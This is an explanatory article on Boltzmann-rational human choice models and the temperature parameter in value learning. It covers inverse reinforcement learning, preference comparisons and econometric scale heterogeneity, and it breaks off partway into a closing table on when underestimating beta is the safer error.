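# Misspecified human choice models and errors of temperature in value learning

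## What is a human choice model, and what does its temperature mean?

A human choice model is a rule that gives the probability of each choice a person could make, given their preferences. Economists use such rules to forecast, for example, how many commuters will take the bus. Researchers in artificial intelligence mostly use them to build systems that infer what a person wants from the choices that person makes. This is called value learning, and it exists because it is hard to write down what one wants. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that has to insert a peg into a hole using only camera images. Even for this task, the reward function, which defines numerically how well the robot is doing, is not trivial, and most real tasks need a far more complicated one.

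Inferring a person's preferences from their choices requires an assumption about how they choose. Suppose a guest takes tea when coffee was also on offer. If the guest always takes the drink they like better, they like tea better. If they grabbed a cup without looking, their choice is no evidence of their taste. And if they took the tea because there was only one coffee left and somebody else wanted it, they may well like coffee better. Skalse and Abate (2023) make the same point about behaviour in general in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, where they say that inferring a reward function from what a person does requires an assumption about how preferences lead to behaviour.

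### The Boltzmann formula

The usual assumption is that people mostly pick what they prefer, and that a mistake becomes rarer the more it costs. As a formula:

P(c) = exp(β × v(c)) / [sum of exp(β × v(c′)) over all the options c′]

Here v(c) is the value of option c to the person, exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and the sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. β is the temperature parameter. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe it as a coefficient for how rational the person is, and they call somebody who chooses this way Boltzmann-rational. Other authors call the same formula softmax, conditional logit or noisy rationality.

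If two options are worth 1 and 0, a person with β = 0 picks the better one 50% of the time, because both exponentials equal 1. With β = 1 the probability rises to 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), or 73%, and with β = 3 it rises to 20.1 / (20.1 + 1), or 95%. A higher β means less noise. As β approaches infinity, the person always picks the best option, and ties are split evenly. Bierlaire derives this limit in *Derivation of the logit model*.

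Papers use the term "inverse temperature" for parameters with opposite effects. In physics, a higher temperature means more disorder. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) follow this convention in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defining the temperature as 1 divided by their parameter. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) accordingly calls β the *inverse* temperature. *Showing versus Doing*, a paper on teaching by demonstration, also calls its parameter an inverse temperature, but it divides the values by that parameter, so a larger number means more noise. Anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check the formula rather than rely on the label.

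Only differences in value matter in this formula. Adding 1,000 to the value of every option multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor, which cancels. The formula therefore assumes that a person choosing between options worth 1,001 and 1,000 errs exactly as often as one choosing between options worth 1 and 0, which is not obviously true of real people.

### Where the formula comes from

One justification for the Boltzmann formula supposes that a person gives each option its value plus a random error, and picks the option with the highest total. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927, with normally distributed errors. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce started instead from an axiom, independence from irrelevant alternatives, under which the odds between two options stay the same when further options become available. The axiom implies that each option's probability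 is proportional to some positive number attached to it, and if that number is exp(β × value), the result is the Boltzmann formula. McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) explains how the two approaches are connected. If the errors are independent draws from one distribution, Luce's form follows exactly when that distribution is the Gumbel (which McFadden calls the Weibull), a lopsided bell curve with its long tail on the high side.

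On this account, β measures the size of the errors, which have a standard deviation of about 1.28 / β. When β = 1, the typical error is larger than the gap between the options worth 1 and 0. When β = 3, it is less than half the gap.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) contrasts two interpretations of the errors in a choice model. In the psychological interpretation, choice is random in itself, whereas in McFadden's, each person chooses deterministically and the randomness represents what the analyst does not know about them. The difference hardly matters to an economist forecasting bus use, but it matters a good deal for a system that is supposed to serve somebody. If choice is random in itself, a choice against v is a slip that a helpful system would correct. But if the choice reflects a taste that v leaves out,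 as in McFadden's interpretation, correcting it would mean overruling the person. The formula is the same in both cases, and observing one choice per person cannot show which interpretation is right.

The other justification is the principle of maximum entropy, which recommends the most random distribution that fits what is known. Suppose three dishes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to a diner, and we know only that the average value of the diner's choices is 0.75. The diner could alternate between the best dish and the middle one, or order the best dish three times in four and the worst one otherwise. But the first habit implies that the diner never orders the worst dish, the second implies that they never order the middle one, and we have no evidence for either. The most random distribution with an average of 0.75 gives the three dishes probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%, which match the Boltzmann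 formula with β at about 1.67.

Jeon and colleagues derive the formula this way for a person who accepts a reward that is, on average, a fixed amount below the best possible. The larger the shortfall, the lower the β. Gleave and Toyer add a reason for trusting the principle. If an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those that fit the data, the maximum-entropy guess minimizes the worst-case expected penalty for bad predictions.

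Neither derivation is evidence about how people behave, although it is reassuring that they give the same formula. The first assumes that the errors are independent and follow a particular distribution (Thurstone's normal errors give a different formula). The second describes what a modeller who knows only one average should believe. It gives no reason to expect the β that fits a diner's choices to also fit the same person's choice of house.

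### Pairs and sequences

With only two options, A and B, the formula simplifies to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (v(A) − v(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, the natural model for learning from comparisons, where a system shows a person two things and asks which is better. In robotics the two things are usually trajectories, complete records of what the robot did from start to finish. An advantage of this setting is that everybody knows what the options were.

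The other main setting is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which the evidence is a demonstration, meaning a series of actions such as a driver's route through town. Because an action now changes what is possible later, Ramachandran and Amir multiply β by the action's long-run value rather than its immediate reward. The long-run value is the reward now plus the discounted rewards still to come, assuming the person acts optimally from then on. Suppose one road gives a reward of 1 at once and nothing afterwards, and another gives nothing at once and 2 at the next step. With a discount of 0.9 per step, their long-run values are 1 and 1.8. A driver with β = 1 takes the second road 69% of the time, and one with β = 3 takes it 92% of the time. If the driver's habits do not change along the way, the probability of the whole route is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

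Early IRL had no β. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumed that observed behaviour was optimal, which is the Boltzmann rule with β at infinity. Under that assumption, one wrong turn can rule out the driver's true reward function, whereas a finite β only makes the wrong turn improbable.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) built a version on the maximum-entropy principle in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Its later "causal" form, which Gleave and Toyer describe as the most popular formulation of IRL, treats the person as maximising reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. This person allows for their own future randomness when planning, whereas the person in Ramachandran and Amir's rule makes mistakes now but plans as though they will never make another.

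### From choices back to preferences

Given a choice model, there are two common ways to get from the choices to a reward function.

Maximum likelihood picks the single reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. If a person chooses tea over coffee on 73 of 100 mornings and the system assumes β = 1, the best-fitting gap in value between the two is about 1, because a gap of 1 gives tea a 73% probability. The system has to assume β because choices alone determine only the product of β and the gap. In large problems, the reward function may be a neural network, which is fitted by adjusting its weights.

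Bayesian inference assigns a probability to every candidate reward function and updates it after each choice. Suppose there are only two candidates, which start out equally likely. In the first, tea is worth 1 and coffee 0, and in the second the values are reversed. If the person chooses tea once, the probability of the first candidate rises to 73% with β = 1 and to 95% with β = 3, but stays at 50% with β = 0. So β sets how much a single choice counts as evidence. Ramachandran and Amir describe their version of the parameter as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well.

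They prefer to keep the whole distribution because a demonstration rarely contains enough information to single out one reward function. In their small example of an agent moving between four states, a high reward at any one of three states would explain what the agent does. Keeping the whole distribution takes more computation, however. In 2022 Gleave and Toyer wrote that Bayesian IRL had worked only in fairly simple environments, while entropy-based methods, which return a single answer, had scaled up to simulated robots. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* had already proposed using comparisons to get around the computational difficulty. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approximates the distribution instead of calculating it exactly, but still takes Boltzmann rationality as the standard model of the expert.

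### Misspecification

Misspecification is a mismatch between the choice model a system assumes and the process that produced the choices. Skalse and Abate think some misspecification is unavoidable outside very narrow domains, and cite work that found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models. The mismatch can occur in different parts of the formula.

A choice model can be wrong only in β. For example, the person may follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 while the system assumes β = 3. In the tea example, the system's confidence after one cup is then 95%, when it should be 73%.

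The choice rule itself can also be wrong, and then no value of β fixes it. McFadden gives an example, developed from an objection that the economist Gerard Debreu raised against Luce in 1960, in which people are evenly split between a pony and a bicycle. If they are also offered a second bicycle that differs only in colour, Luce's axiom keeps the odds between the pony and the first bicycle at one to one, so each of the three options should get a third of the choices. A more plausible result is half for the pony and a quarter for each bicycle, because the people who preferred the pony still do. No β produces this split, since three options of equal value get a third each at any β. A system that fits the formula to these choices with β = 1 will assign the pony a value 0.69 higher than a bicycle's, even though the same people show no preference when offered one of each.

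Other, more familiar departures include risk aversion and giving too much weight to the near future. Assuming the wrong rule does not always ruin the result. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on two kinds of simulated agents that did not follow the Boltzmann rule. One had stopped learning before it reached the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method still recovered the rewards with a smaller error than Ng and Russell's algorithm.

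Finally, the system can have the right rule and the right β but the wrong list of options. The sum in the formula runs over everything the person could have chosen, and somebody has to guess what those options were unless the person was explicitly asked to compare them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed a cheaper, fuller pack. With only one pack in view, the probability of choosing it is 100% under any reward function, so the purchase is no evidence of taste. A robot that includes both packs in the sum infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The error would be obvious if the shopper had picked something missing from the robot's list, but it goes undetected here because the pack they bought is on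 both lists.

These errors can be hard to distinguish when only the choices are observed. For example, a shopper who firmly prefers the cheap pack but overlooks it every other time buys each pack half the time. The Boltzmann formula predicts the same split for someone with β = 0.

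## When does a wrong temperature make no difference?

Someone who picks tea over coffee 88% of the time may value tea 2 units more than coffee and have β = 1, or value it only 1 unit more and have β = 2. These choices depend only on the product of β and the difference in value, so observing more of them can't show which description is right, but for many purposes we don't need to know.

### Why the ranking survives

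Let β be the person's true temperature parameter and β′ the one the system assumes. To reproduce the person's choices, the system needs inferred values v̂ that satisfy

β′ × v̂(c) = β × v(c)

for every option c. (It could also add the same constant to every option, which changes nothing.) Dividing by β′ gives

v̂(c) = (β / β′) × v(c)

The system recovers the true values multiplied by a single positive number. If it models the person as noisier than they are, that number is above 1 and the gaps between values come out too large; if it models them as more consistent, the gaps come out too small. In both cases the best option stays the best, and a gap that was twice as large as another still is. Choices between gambles also stay the same, since expected values are multiplied by the same number.

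The argument also applies to sequences of actions. An action's long-run value is a discounted sum of rewards, so doubling every reward doubles every long-run value and leaves the best plan unchanged. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove the general result for IRL in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

With maximum likelihood, the choice of β′ does not affect the ranking, even if the person is not Boltzmann-rational. For any set of recorded choices, the values that fit best under β′ = 5 are exactly one fifth of those that fit best under β′ = 1. Refitting a model with several values of β′ must therefore give the same ranking each time, so the agreement is not evidence that the ranking is correct.

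Analysts usually set β to 1, which defines one unit of value as the gap at which a person picks the better of two options 73% of the time. SAS's software manual *The BCHOICE Procedure (Experimental)* explains that the fitted coefficients then measure each feature's effect relative to the noise. This convention makes it easy to forget that β is there, and the Transport and Mobility Laboratory's lecture slides, *Multinomial logit*, warn that "not identifiable" does not mean "not existing".

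All of this assumes that the system is free to multiply its values by β / β′, that the same β applies to all the choices, and that nobody compares the inferred values with anything from outside the model. These assumptions fail in four common cases: the size of the reward is fixed in advance, a prior favours some sizes, the reward is weighed against something in fixed units, or the data mix sources with different β.

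### Rewards of a fixed size

A system that picks its reward function from a finite list may fail because the list lacks the rescaled version. Suppose the list has two candidates. In the "biscuit" candidate, tea beats coffee by 1 and biscuits beat cake. In the "cake" candidate, tea beats coffee by 2 and cake beats biscuits. The biscuit candidate is true and the guest has β = 2, so they choose tea 88% of the time. A system that assumes β = 1 predicts 73% under the biscuit candidate and 88% under the cake candidate. After enough choices between tea and coffee, it will assign almost all its probability to the cake candidate and serve cake to somebody who prefers biscuits. It needed a reward function in which tea beats coffee by 2 and biscuits beat cake, but the list did not include one.

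Another way to fix the size is to require a unit vector. Here the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Consider a passenger who weights speed at 0.6 and comfort at 0.8, with β = 2. When two rides differ only by one unit of speed, the passenger picks the faster one 77% of the time. When they differ only by one unit of comfort, the passenger picks the more comfortable one 83% of the time. A system that assumes β = 1 would fit these figures perfectly with weights of 1.2 and 1.6, but that vector has length 2. With a unit vector, the system cannot predict more than 73% for either kind of choice.

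The size of the error depends on the mix of questions. With equal numbers of each kind, the best-fitting weights are 0.63 for speed and 0.78 for comfort, which is slightly off but in the right order. With ten times as many questions about speed, the best-fitting weights are 0.92 and 0.40, which wrongly ranks speed above comfort. This happens because the weights must have length 1, and most of that length goes to the kind of question that came up most. With the right β, the mix of questions would have made no difference. Fitting the weights freely and shrinking them to length 1 afterwards also avoids the problem.

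### Priors that favour some sizes

In Bayesian inference, a prior can interfere with the rescaling without ruling it out. Say the system measures the value of each drink relative to water, and its prior for each value is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The person has chosen tea over water in 730 of 1,000 comparisons and cocoa over water in 8 of 10. These are the most probable values under two assumptions about β:

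| Assumed β | Tea | Cocoa | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | Tea |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | Cocoa |

With β at 1, the choices alone imply a value of 1.39 for cocoa. That is rather high under the prior, and ten comparisons are too few to outweigh the prior, so the estimate drops below the one for tea. With β at 5, the choices imply a value of only 0.28, which the prior barely changes. The ranking now depends on β, which the choices cannot determine.

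Penalties on large weights, a standard precaution against overfitting in machine learning, have the same effect. Narrowing the prior to a standard deviation of 0.2 when raising β from 1 to 5 could cancel this effect, but a prior that has to change with β does not represent a belief about the size of the person's preferences.

### Costs in fixed units

Now suppose an assistant can fetch tea to replace the coffee already on the table. The person has β = 2 and would gain 1 from the switch, but waiting for the tea would make them worse off by 1.5. The assistant should fetch the tea only if the gain exceeds this loss. If it assumes β′ = 1, it infers a gain of 2, fetches the tea and leaves the person 0.5 worse off, even though it was right that they prefer tea. Assuming too high a β can cause the opposite mistake. With β′ = 4, the assistant infers a gain of 0.5 and would not fetch the tea even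 if the loss from waiting were only 0.6.

The assistant went wrong because it learned the gain from choices but got the cost from somewhere else. If it had inferred both from the same person's choices, it would have estimated the cost as 3 and stayed where it was. For the same reason, a wrong β does not affect willingness to pay, which economists calculate by dividing the value of a feature by the value of a dollar. A wrong β does matter when a designer sets the other side of the comparison by hand, as with a fee, a time limit or the KL penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point.

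A business that gets β wrong can lose money even when it knows what customers are willing to pay. Hauser, Eggers and Selove (2019), in *The Strategic Implications of Scale in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, studied surveys in which people choose between hypothetical products. A firm setting a price has to weigh what it earns per sale against how many customers it would lose by charging more, which depends on β. If β is high, a small price difference moves many buyers, and competition drives prices down.

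Hauser and colleagues used preferences from a smartwatch survey to calculate the prices that two competing firms would end up charging at different values of β, which they call scale. Over a range typical of such surveys, the predicted price varied by $158. Multiplied by the 11.9 million Apple Watches sold in 2016, this comes to more than $1.8 billion, an illustrative figure that assumes constant sales. The range of β is realistic, since the researchers' own estimates of relative scale ran from 0.35 to 1.00 depending on how they conducted the survey, such as whether it used realistic images or only text.

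The choice of product can also change. If the first firm sells a silver watch and β is 0.8, a second firm earns a higher relative profit with a gold watch (81.2) than with a silver one (72.7). If β is 0.4, it earns more by copying the silver watch (112.6) than by selling a gold one (106.6). Even a survey that describes its respondents perfectly can mislead the second firm, because people may choose more or less consistently in a shop than on a questionnaire.

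### Data from several sources

When choices come from sources with different values of β, a system that assumes one β for all of them multiplies the inferred values by a different number for each source. Suppose a person fills in a questionnaire carefully, with β = 2, but taps hurriedly at a phone, with β = 0.5. To them, tea is worth 1 more than coffee and cocoa is worth 2 more. If the questionnaire offers only tea and coffee, and the phone app only cocoa and coffee, they will pick tea 88% of the time on the questionnaire and cocoa 73% of the time on the phone. A system that assumes β = 1 for both infers that tea is worth 2 more than coffee and cocoa only 1 more, so it ranks tea above cocoa. Any other single β would still give the wrong ranking, because it would rescale both numbers by the same factor.

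Overlap between the sources would help. If the phone app also offered tea and coffee, the estimated gap between them would be 2 from the questionnaire and 0.5 from the phone. The system could then infer that β is four times as high on the questionnaire, provided the person wants the same thing in both settings.

The sources can also be different people. Ann would gain 1 from an open window and has β = 3, while Bob would gain 2 from a closed one and has β = 1. A system that assumes β = 1 for both overestimates Ann's gain because her choices are more consistent than it assumes. It infers gains of 3 and 2 and opens the window, although closing it has the higher total value, if different people's values can be added up at all.

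### The scale parameter in econometrics

Economists and market researchers have debated this problem for decades under the name "scale parameter". Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, pointed out that marketing researchers widely used logit models but generally did not recognise that the unit of value depends on the amount of noise. Two groups of customers with identical tastes will get different coefficients if one group chooses more randomly. An analyst who compares the raw coefficients may conclude that the noisier group cares less about price, when in fact the noise has shrunk all of that group's coefficients by the same factor.

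Davis, Burton and Kragt describe models that estimate the difference in noise between the groups, assuming the groups have the same preferences. The problem is harder when people may differ in both noise and preferences. Modern choice models often give each person their own weights for price, quality and so on, drawn from a distribution over the population. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, took up the argument that much of the apparent variation in tastes is really variation in β, which scales all of a person's weights together. They built a model with both kinds of variation and compared it with simpler ones on ten data sets. Greene and Hensher (2010), in *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?*, also fitted a model with both, and interpreted the results as separate measurements of noise and taste.

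Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, think this interpretation is wrong. They don't dispute that people differ in β, but they argue that each person's choices reveal only the product of β and the weights, so a model that lets the weights vary together already allows for differences in β. Multiplying by a separate random β adds no information about people. It only makes the distribution of the product more flexible, which usually improves the fit.

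Hess and Rose demonstrate this with a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in time and cost. When the sensitivities to time and cost followed correlated normal distributions, adding a random β improved the log-likelihood (a standard measure of fit) by 307, which earlier researchers would have taken as proof that people differ in β. Hess and Rose then switched to lognormal distributions. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so a random β no longer made the shape of the distributions more flexible, and the improvement fell from 307 to 3.

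Two of the lognormal models describe human behaviour quite differently but fit almost equally well. One has sensitivities that vary together and no separate β, while the other has independent sensitivities and a β that varies between people. Their log-likelihoods, both about −9,326, differ by only 0.25.

Guessing is also risky. When Hess and Rose assumed that people had the same relative tastes and differed only in β, the estimated value of an hour's travel time fell to 8.65 kroner, from 37.91 in a model that treated everyone as identical. The model with varying β fitted far better, but Hess and Rose warn against drawing conclusions about noise from it, because a random β will absorb differences in taste if nothing else can vary.

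Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, extend the argument to the other models in common use and find that none of them separates differences in scale from other sources of correlation. In one of their examples, buyers of household appliances who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to attractive financing. They may like both kinds of offer, or they may be less influenced by things outside the model. The correlation combines both effects, and researchers cannot tell from the data how much each contributes.

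Separating noise from taste requires information or assumptions beyond the choices themselves. Hess and Rose suggest explaining β through measurable characteristics of the person or the task, or adding a second kind of data, such as how engaged a respondent was with the survey. They advise caution, because a characteristic that affects noise may also affect taste. For example, a tired respondent may be careless or may want something simpler. Another way to fix the unit is to measure value in dollars. Hess and Train show that the amount of noise is then the inverse of the price coefficient, so a β can be estimated for each person. But this assumes a dollar is worth the same to everyone, and a buyer who ignores a $10 difference may be rich rather than careless.

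## What happens when people are assumed to be more or less consistent than they are?

If the reward has a fixed size, a system cannot make up for a wrong β by rescaling its values. Suppose a person prefers A to B by 1 and has β = 1. They pick A 73% of the time, but in three observed choices they pick A once and B twice. Such a person picks B at least twice in three choices 18% of the time. The system starts with a 50% probability that A is better by 1 and a 50% probability that B is.

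The choice of A cancels one of the choices of B, which leaves a single B as evidence. A system that assumes the true β then assigns 73% probability to the wrong answer. Assuming β = 5 raises this to 99.3%, and assuming β = 0.2 lowers it to 55%. In this example, the assumed β changes how confident the system is in the wrong answer, but not which answer it favors.

The confidence does damage when the system acts on it. Say the system can keep offering the same choice, and acts as soon as it is 90% sure:

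| Assumed β | Lead that one option needs | Average number of choices | Chance of acting on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11 | 24 | about 1 in 60,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 5% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 27% |

A system that assumes too low a β asks the person about 18 extra questions. If it assumes too high a β, it acts on the first answer, which is wrong more than a quarter of the time.

### The argument for guessing low

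In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) conclude that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. They advise designers without a good estimate to guess low.

Their argument builds on *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020), which studies a related misjudgement. Somebody steering a robot arm with a joystick might want to keep a cup of coffee upright, but be unable to do better than spilling three quarters of it. If the robot assumes that they could have kept the cup level, it concludes that they wanted to spill the coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a robot that overestimates what people are able to demonstrate can end up certain of the wrong reward function, while one that underestimates their abilities learns nothing in the worst case. The proofs assume that people always pick the best option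 open to them.

Ghosal and colleagues make a similar argument about β in three propositions. One is that, under the true reward function, the probability of choosing an option worse than the best one by some amount is at most exp(−β × that amount). For an option worse by 1, the limit is 37% with β = 1 and 0.7% with β = 5, so a system that assumes β = 5 almost rules out the true reward function after one such choice. Another is that a higher β concentrates the system's probability on fewer reward functions.

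The remaining proposition is too strong. It is meant to show that guessing low is safe even when the person never errs, because the true reward function is then among the best-fitting ones at any β. But the proof compares reward functions only by the value they give to the chosen option, and leaves out the other options in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. Suppose a person values tea at 0.8 and coffee at 0.6, always takes tea, and the system only considers pairs of values whose squares add up to 1. At any finite β above 0, the best-fitting pair is the one with the widest gap, 0.71 for tea and −0.71 for coffee. The system ranks the two drinks correctly, but it would serve nothing if the only alternative were coffee.

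Overconfidence does not always lead to a bad decision. In the three-choice example, all three systems considered B more likely, so all three would have picked B. A high assumed β changes the decision only if it changes which reward function seems most likely, which can happen when the candidates disagree about what the person cares about. Suppose a guest cares either about drinks, in which case tea beats coffee by 1, or only about snacks, in which case they pick drinks at random. The guest actually cares about drinks, has β = 1, and takes tea four times out of five, which is the most likely result. Starting from 50%, the probability of the true candidate becomes 71% if the system assumes β = 1, 57% if it assumes 0.2, and 17% if it assumes 5. With β = 5, a tea lover would almost never take coffee, so the one coffee is stronger evidence against the true candidate than the four teas are for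 it.

More data makes this worse. After the guest has chosen tea 73 times out of 100, a system that assumes β = 0.2 assigns a 98% probability to the guest caring about drinks, while one that assumes β = 5 assigns almost no probability to it. In this example, any assumed β above about 2.2 eventually leads to the wrong conclusion, whereas one that is too low only slows learning.

### Tests with simulated people

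Ghosal and colleagues ran most of their tests on a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles. A reward function assigns a value to each of four colours, and its size is fixed because the squares of the four values add up to 1. The simulated people gave feedback by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes, or choosing where the robot should stop on its planned route (an "e-stop"). After five pieces of feedback, the system averaged the possible reward functions, weighted by their probability, and planned for the average. The researchers measured regret on a scale where 0 means the plan is as good as one made with the true reward function and 1 means it is no better than moving at random.

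One study compared three ways of setting β, which measures how consistently a person chooses the higher-reward option. The default was 1, an "oracle" version used the true β, and a third version fitted β in a calibration phase. In that phase, the person gave five pieces of feedback on each of four reward functions that the system already knew, so it could distinguish noise in the feedback from what the person valued. The fitted β was off by only 0.05 to 0.06 on average, and using it worked about as well as using the true β. The default did much worse with people noisier than β = 1, but lost little with people who were more consistent.

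Underestimating β did increase the squared error between the inferred and true colour values, although the regret stayed about the same. The researchers attribute this to reward functions that have different values but lead to the same behaviour. The error doesn't matter for a robot that only has to choose a route, but it could mislead one that weighs the inferred values against a fee or a time limit.

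The simulations also confound the direction of the error with how consistent the person was. The default β was always 1, so it was too high only for noisy people and too low only for consistent ones. Five choices by a consistent person are good evidence under almost any assumed β, so a wrong value does less harm. Ghosal and colleagues partly address this in an additional test on short-sighted simulated people, where they changed the assumed β instead. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 brought the results closer to those of the fitted version, and raising it to 5 made them worse.

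*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests both overestimates and underestimates of β. The researchers chose four values of β, ranging from nearly random to optimal behaviour, and trained their system on each kind of demonstrator under each of the four assumptions. They repeated this 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, and measured how much less probability the system gave to the best action than the demonstrator did. With few demonstrations, the system did best when it assumed a lower β than the true one. Overall, a slight underestimate also did less harm than an overestimate. The system did not fix the size of the reward, but its prior favoured some sizes over others, so the asymmetry can appear without a strict limit on reward size. However, the test measured action probabilities rather than regret, and it supports only slight underestimates.

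### Biases that no β describes

Real people also make systematic errors, which are not Boltzmann noise at any β. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three of them, using definitions from Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021). A myopic person gives too little weight to later rewards, an "extremal" person judges a route mostly by its most intense moment, and an optimist overrates the chance of good outcomes. All three simulated people also had ordinary noise with β = 1, so the default setting had the right amount of noise and left out only the bias.

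Fitting β reduced the regret from demonstrations by myopic and extremal people. For people who had both biases at a moderate level, the average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for a system that knew the exact biases. The standard errors were 0.12, 0.08 and 0.10, so the last two figures are too close to tell apart. A biased person looks noisy to a system that knows the reward function but not the bias, so calibration tends to lower β. The system then draws weaker conclusions from the feedback.

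For optimists, fitting β made no difference. The researchers found that the best-fitting β varied a lot from one reward function to another, so a value from the calibration phase did not carry over to a new task. They also found that even a perfectly transferable β would not help with somebody who discounts the future by 90% per step. The Boltzmann formula fits this person's behaviour well, but about equally well under every candidate reward function, so the behaviour carries too little information about what the person wants, whatever the value of β.

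The benefit of fitting β also depended on the kind of feedback. With myopic comparisons, fitting β helped over a narrower range of discount rates, because outside that range even a system given the correct model of the bias could not recover the reward well. With myopic e-stops, the improvement was small and not significant.

A single β also doesn't help when most comparisons are wrong in the same direction, because training with any positive β then favours the wrong answer. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, trained a language model on comparisons in which an answer reflecting a cognitive bias was preferred to the correct one three times out of four. With β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0, the trained model gave the correct answer about 1.7% of the time on the larger of two data sets, down from 42.4% before training.

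Horter and colleagues got 67.6% by setting β separately for each comparison. Another language model estimated how likely the preferred answer was to reflect a bias, and they set β lower when the estimate was higher. This effectively ignores the suspicious comparisons, and it works only if something can identify them. For the four types of bias that the judging model detected less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most one percentage point. The biased preferences were also simulated, so we don't yet know how well the method works on the mixture of errors that real annotators make.

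### Choosing what to ask

β has a second role when the system decides what kind of feedback to request. A common approach is to pick the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one that should reduce the system's uncertainty most. In the case of A and B, one comparison by a person with β = 1 is worth 0.16 bits on average, where one bit would settle the matter. With β = 10 it is worth almost a full bit, and with β = 0.1 only 0.002 bits. If a person compares routes carefully but is clumsy at demonstrating them, a system that assumes the same β for both may keep asking for demonstrations.

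Even when people are equally consistent in all kinds of feedback, the best kind to ask for depends on how consistent they are (β). Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative for consistent people, but comparisons were better for noisy ones. They explain this with a small artificial example, roughly like a host trying to find out whether a guest cares about drinks, snacks or music. A consistent guest with a free choice picks what matters to them, while the host learns nothing from offering tea or coffee if the guest only cares about music. But a noisy guest with a free choice will probably pick one of the many options that reveal little. Asking them to choose between two very different drinks at least removes those options. In the researchers' example, demonstrations become more informative than comparisons once β rises above about 1.

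They then tested whether the correct β matters more for choosing questions or for interpreting the answers, by giving the system the correct values for one, both or neither. In one test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for e-stops, and the default was 1 for everything. Having the correct β was particularly important here for choosing questions. Interpreting comparisons as if they had β = 1 underestimated their β but did little harm, while failing to ask for comparisons did a lot of harm.

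In another test, the true β values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for e-stops, and the default was 10. Even with the wrong β, the system correctly asked mostly for demonstrations, but it then treated the answers as far more reliable than they were. The correct β therefore mattered more for interpreting feedback than for choosing what to ask. The advice to guess low applies to interpreting feedback. When the system also chooses the questions, underestimating β for the most reliable kind of feedback can hurt performance.

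### A study with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a user study on the same kind of grid. Seven people, aged 21 to 58, each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers made the demonstrations hard on purpose by running the game at six steps per second and having the player's piece keep sliding in its last direction unless the player pressed another key. The comparisons had no time limit, and people could see how many steps each route spent on each colour.

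For each of a person's five reward functions, the researchers fitted β on the other four and compared the results with those from the default of 1, for a total of 35 trials. Fitting β improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and for a system that chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), because people answered them almost perfectly.

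These results support fitting β separately for each kind of feedback, but the evidence is weaker than the p-values imply. Each person's five trials are not independent of each other, and the researchers chose to make demonstrations difficult. The study also did not test a deliberately low β, so the evidence that underestimating β is the safer error comes from simulations and theory.

Calibration is also hard outside a laboratory. The participants saw the reward function on the screen and tried to score points, and people may be more or less careful when they act on their own preferences. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to estimate β in practice.

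One option is to infer β together with the reward. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) does this with a separate β between −1 and 1 for each crowdworker, where a negative β describes somebody who tends to pick the worse option. Joint inference also needs a rule that fixes the reward's scale, because comparisons alone cannot. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) fixes it by requiring the reward's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, and infers the temperature along with them. Fixing the scale makes a wrong β harmful, but it also makes it possible to learn β from the choices. In the previous section's passenger example, the weights fitted freely with β set to 1 have length 2. The true weights have length 1, so the passenger's true β is 2.

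A person may need more than one β even for a single kind of feedback. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses one β for a person's first demonstrations and another for those they give after the robot draws their attention to features they had neglected.

### When guessing low is the safer error

The case for guessing low depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose the system from the beginning of this section sees three choices and then has to act on one answer or do nothing. Acting on the right answer gains 1, and the system acts only if it expects to come out ahead. These are its average results when the wrong answer loses 5 and when it loses 3:

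| Assumed β | Wrong answer loses 5 | Wrong answer loses 3 |
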